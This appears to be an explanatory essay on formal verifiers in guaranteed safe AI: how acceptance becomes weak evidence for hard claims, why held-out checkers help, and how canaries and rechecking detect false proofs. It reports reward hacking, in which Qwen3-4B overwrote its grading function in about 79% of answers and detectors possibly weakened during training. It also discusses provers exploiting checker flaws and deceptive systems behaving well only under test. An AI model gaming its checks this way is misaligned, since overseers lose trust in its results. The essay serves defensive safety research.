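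- As a reward, its verdicts change the model. Training makes accepted outputs more likely, whatever the reason they passed.
- As a filter, its verdicts select among candidates from a model that stays the same. A search program might generate a million controllers and keep the first with an accepted safety proof.
- As final evidence, its verdict supports a decision, such as whether to deploy the controller.

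Dalrymple and colleagues describe a version of guaranteed safe AI that combines all three. They outline a training loop in which one model translates mathematical texts into formal statements and another tries to prove them. Accepted proofs train the prover. If a proved statement also helps to prove other statements, as its informal original does, the loop treats it as a correct translation and uses it to train the translator. In the finished system, the verifier must approve every output before it can affect the world, and its certificate is the evidence of safety.

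Dalrymple and colleagues don't say whether one program should do all three jobs. They discuss optimisation against the specification, which is why they want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. They also worry that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. They rely mainly on simplicity to make the verifier trustworthy, pointing out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof. In the main text, they don't consider a prover that has learned in training to exploit a mistake in that code.

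They do suggest a precaution for training the prover, letting it only interact with a theorem prover and add facts to a formal library. This would limit what the model learns about the outside world, but it would leave the verifier as the main thing the model could explore. And if a contradictory theorem got into the library, the model could cite it to prove anything. Even a sound checker would accept those proofs if it didn't check the library's contents.

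### Why acceptance is weaker evidence for harder claims

Suppose a search program generates candidate certificates for one claim. Let g be the fraction that are genuine, and f the fraction that are false but pass the verifier. The probability that an accepted certificate is false is then

f / (f + g).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula because a longer search increases both kinds of acceptance in the same proportion. The result depends instead on how common genuine certificates are. The table uses an invented f of one in ten million.

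| Claim | Genuine certificates (g) | Accepted certificates that are false |
|---|---|---|
| True and fairly easy to prove | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| True and hard to prove | 1 in 10 million | 50% |
| True and harder still | 1 in 100 million | 91% |
| False | None | 100% |

The verifier's error rate is the same in every row, but acceptance is good evidence only in the first. If the claim is false, searching ten million candidates has a 63% chance of producing at least one accepted certificate, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.63. Acceptance is therefore the weakest evidence for the hardest claims. The claim that a powerful AI system will never cause serious harm is probably one of these, and it might also be false.

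The real f could be much lower than one in ten million. It could be zero for a model that writes only ordinary tactics and whose proofs are checked against a carefully written statement.

The length of the search doesn't affect the formula, but it is evidence about whether the claim is true. Suppose an engineer gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and expects one candidate in 10,000 to be genuine if the claim is true. If the first acceptance comes on attempt 10,000, the claim has about a 0.3% chance of being false. If it comes on attempt 100,000, the chance is about 96%, because a true claim would almost certainly have produced a genuine certificate sooner. The engineer may instead have underestimated how hard the proof was, but then g is smaller than expected, which also makes the acceptance less convincing. Developers should therefore report how many attempts failed before the one they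 present.

### How training changes the odds

Filtering candidates from a fixed model leaves f and g unchanged, but training can raise both. Once a model finds a repeatable flaw during training, exploits of it can quickly become common, as the earlier calculation about rare exploits showed.

Suppose that g starts at one in 10,000 and f at one in ten million. Training makes genuine certificates ten times more common and false acceptances 10,000 times more common, so both now occur once in 1,000 attempts. The pass rate has risen twentyfold, but half of the accepted certificates are false, compared with 0.1% before. If the claim is false, g stays at zero and training can raise only f.

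Running the same verifier again before deployment won't reveal the problem, because it will accept the same certificates. A different verifier helps only with flaws it doesn't share. For example, 1,000 certificates that passed in training might include 900 that are genuine, 60 that exploit a flaw found only in the training verifier, and 40 that exploit a flaw in both verifiers. The final verifier would reject the 60. Both verifiers would accept the other 940, so their agreement wouldn't reveal that 40 of those, about 4%, are false. The same thing can happen with several tools, as when Rute's false theorem that 1 + 0 = 0 passed all of Lean's ordinary checks.

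### Penalising or screening detected cheating

A developer could also add a second verifier to training to detect cheating. Experiments on programming problems show what might happen. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, using a function called `run_tests` to grade its answers. The model could replace this function by including its own version in an answer, though the prompt didn't mention this. Before training, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. After training without any protection, it cheated in about 79%.

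The researchers tried subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that a detector flagged, and separately tried screening those answers out of the training update. With a perfect detector, the final rate of cheating was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Screening did slightly worse, probably because the model also replaced the test function in some answers that were correct anyway. The detector didn't count these as cheating, so training continued to reward replacing the function.

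Penalties sometimes failed when the detector made mistakes. In one run, the researchers made a perfect detector give the wrong verdict 10% of the time. A cheating answer earned 3.5 points if the detector missed it and 0.5 if the detector caught it, so its average reward was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest but wrong answer usually earned 0.5 and the penalty for cheating was 3 points, so a model that couldn't solve a problem still did better by cheating. A penalty above about 3.33 points would have removed this advantage.

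Some models may also have learned to exploit the detectors. In the runs where cheating took hold, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. One detector was a language model that made more mistakes on long answers, and in one run the answers grew unusually long and it missed cheating. The researchers ran each set-up only three times and say this is too few to establish that the models were evading the detectors. Penalties based on the language-model detector still gave some protection because it flagged most of the cheating, but its many false alarms made the model being trained worse at programming.

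A second proof checker would raise far fewer false alarms than that detector did, but if it missed an exploit once, it would usually miss it every time. A bigger penalty can make up for random misses, but it has no effect on an exploit that is never caught. If training penalised everything the second checker caught, the only exploits still rewarded would be those that use flaws both checkers share.

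### Keeping a verifier out of training

The alternative is to use the second verifier only at the end. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains the advantage with an example about whole models. A developer has a list of training methods, only 10% of which produce an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what its developers want. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model could easily learn to pass it.

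If the developer trains models to pass the test, a pass is probably very weak evidence of alignment, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer uses the test only at the end, and replaces each model that fails with one trained by another randomly chosen method, half of the models that pass will be aligned, because 9% of all models are aligned and pass (0.1 × 0.9) and another 9% are misaligned and pass (0.9 × 0.1). This approach requires more training, since only 18% of models pass and the developer would need between five and six attempts on average.

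The same reasoning applies to certificates. In the third row of the earlier table, 91% of accepted certificates were false. If a held-out verifier rejects 99% of the false ones and none of the genuine ones, the effective f falls from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, and the share of false certificates falls to about 9%. If the developer then adds this verifier to the reward, training will favour the 1% of false certificates that pass both verifiers, and much of the benefit could disappear.

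A held-out test can't make up for a lack of good candidates. The post concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. One commenter adds that the training methods might all fail for the same reason, in which case trying more of them won't help. Likewise, if a claim is false, every certificate accepted for it is false.

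Developers can use some of their good checks in training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve, and that the choice affects the cost of retraining and the developer's ability to measure alignment. A developer who rewarded proofs using only a weak checker might find at the end that the model had learned mostly exploits. It makes more sense to train with a strict harness and one or two good kernels, and to keep at least one verifier that works very differently out of training.

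Some existing checkers would be poor choices for the reserve. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives directly from Lean's official kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". Sonanoda is an experimental variant of nanoda that skips some comparisons to save time. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that sonanoda rejected all 49 invalid proofs in its tests, which is a good sign, but a model could find a flaw that none of those tests cover. A team that had trained with nanoda would also learn little from a checker that shares most of nanoda's code. In the thread that GasStationManager started, Rute suggested periodically translating Lean proofs into other logics so that Rocq or Metamath could check them. These systems share much less code with Lean, although the translation program could contain mistakes.

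A model that can read a verifier's source code can study it even if the verifier is left out of the reward. Keeping the verifier private would make it harder to study, but would also prevent outsiders from inspecting it. Information also leaks through the developer, because each time the held-out verifier rejects a result and the developer changes the training in response, the verifier becomes slightly more likely to accept the next model's results. The Alignment Forum post says that this happens in ordinary machine learning but that it is a much smaller problem than training on the test directly.

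### Fixing the statement before the search

All these verifiers can correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. A developer who can revise the specification during a search might unintentionally keep revising it until the verifier accepts a proof. Suppose each version of a safety specification has an independent 2% chance of leaving out an important hazard. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has left out such a hazard is 33%, and that version may well be the easiest to satisfy.

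Fixing the statement before the search prevents this kind of selection, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the original statement. It can also be too rigid, because a search may reveal that a specification is impossible to meet, which is a good reason to change it. Someone other than the developer should then review the change, and the certificate should include a record of earlier versions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems generate cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. A reviewer could use these cases to see what the new version allows that the old one didn't.

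### Measuring false acceptance with known-false statements

A developer can also estimate f using GasStationManager's canaries, the false theorems planted among training problems. For a controller, the developer could plant versions known to be unsafe. In the water-tank example, the controller with the mistyped limit of 79 can heat the water to 82 °C, so any accepted proof that it stays at or below 80 °C reveals a flaw.

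Canaries are good at detecting exploits that have become common. If a model gets a false proof accepted once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts at canaries have about a 95% chance of catching the exploit. Canaries are much less useful for showing that false acceptances are extremely rare. A developer would need about 30 million attempts without an acceptance to show with 95% confidence that the false-acceptance rate f is below one in ten million. If genuine certificates occur only once in 100 million attempts, keeping the share of false ones below 1% requires an f of about one in ten billion, which would take about 30 billion attempts to show.

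These figures assume that the model treats canaries like any other problem, so canaries need to look plausible. A developer might change one number in a difficult true theorem and confirm with a separate proof that the new version is false. Even then, the canaries could miss an exploit that works only on types of statement they don't include.

GasStationManager also suggested planting both a statement and its negation. If the verifier accepts proofs of both, it has accepted a false statement, even if nobody knows which one is false, so developers can use open problems as tests. This method won't detect a statement that is true but too weak, because a sound verifier will never accept its negation.

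How developers respond to an accepted canary matters as much as how they design it. Penalising the model for proving canaries makes a held-out test part of training, and the model may learn to recognise them. It is safer to leave canaries out of the reward and treat an accepted one as an alarm. Developers can then stop the run, fix the verifier and resume from a copy of the model saved before the exploit appeared.

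Competitions between conventional theorem provers have used similar tests for years. The organisers of one annual contest give the programs statements that aren't theorems to see whether any program claims to have proved one. The rules in TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition* also let them disqualify a program afterwards if they find it unsound before publishing the report, but withdrawing a prize is much easier than undoing the effects of a deployed system.

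### When people can check a certificate again

A false acceptance may be discovered later, because anyone can recheck the certificate at any time. This is an advantage over most evidence about AI systems. A model might behave well during a test and badly afterwards, but a certificate is a fixed file, so even one produced after many attempts to fool the old verifier can't adapt to a new one.

Developers may have to repeat the checks often. Lean's first two soundness fixes of summer 2026 came six days apart, so a developer who checked a certificate with the newest version on 23 July needed to check it again within a week. Older results that relied on `native_decide` also need rechecking because of the flaw Trail of Bits found. Developers can repeat these checks only if they keep the exported proof, the exact statement and the list of permitted axioms.

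Rechecking a certificate works best when the certificate is public and people can wait before relying on it. Both are usually true in mathematics. A power company could also delay installing a verified firewall for a month while outside experts tried other verifiers on the certificate. But it might not want to publish the certificate if the specification describes weaknesses in its network, and then only a few contractors may be able to check it.

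Repeat checks can't help with a bad specification unless someone also rereads the specification, and they come too late to protect training. The model changes soon after it receives a reward, so rejecting the certificate a month later doesn't remove what the model learned from that reward. The developer would have to return to an earlier copy of the model or train the current one further.

They also come too late when a verifier approves actions one at a time and the system carries them out immediately. A verifier that approved one action per second would approve about 600,000 in a week. If someone then fixed a bug in the verifier, the developer could find out which approvals had been wrong, but couldn't recall a dangerous DNA sequence that a machine had already made and shipped.

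The limited approval periods that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would reduce this problem for long-running systems. If a system has to pass the latest verifiers every month, a certificate that depends on a newly fixed bug can remain in use for at most another month, though that is still enough time for serious harm. The held-out verifiers have to check irreversible actions before the system takes them, even if this makes the system slower.
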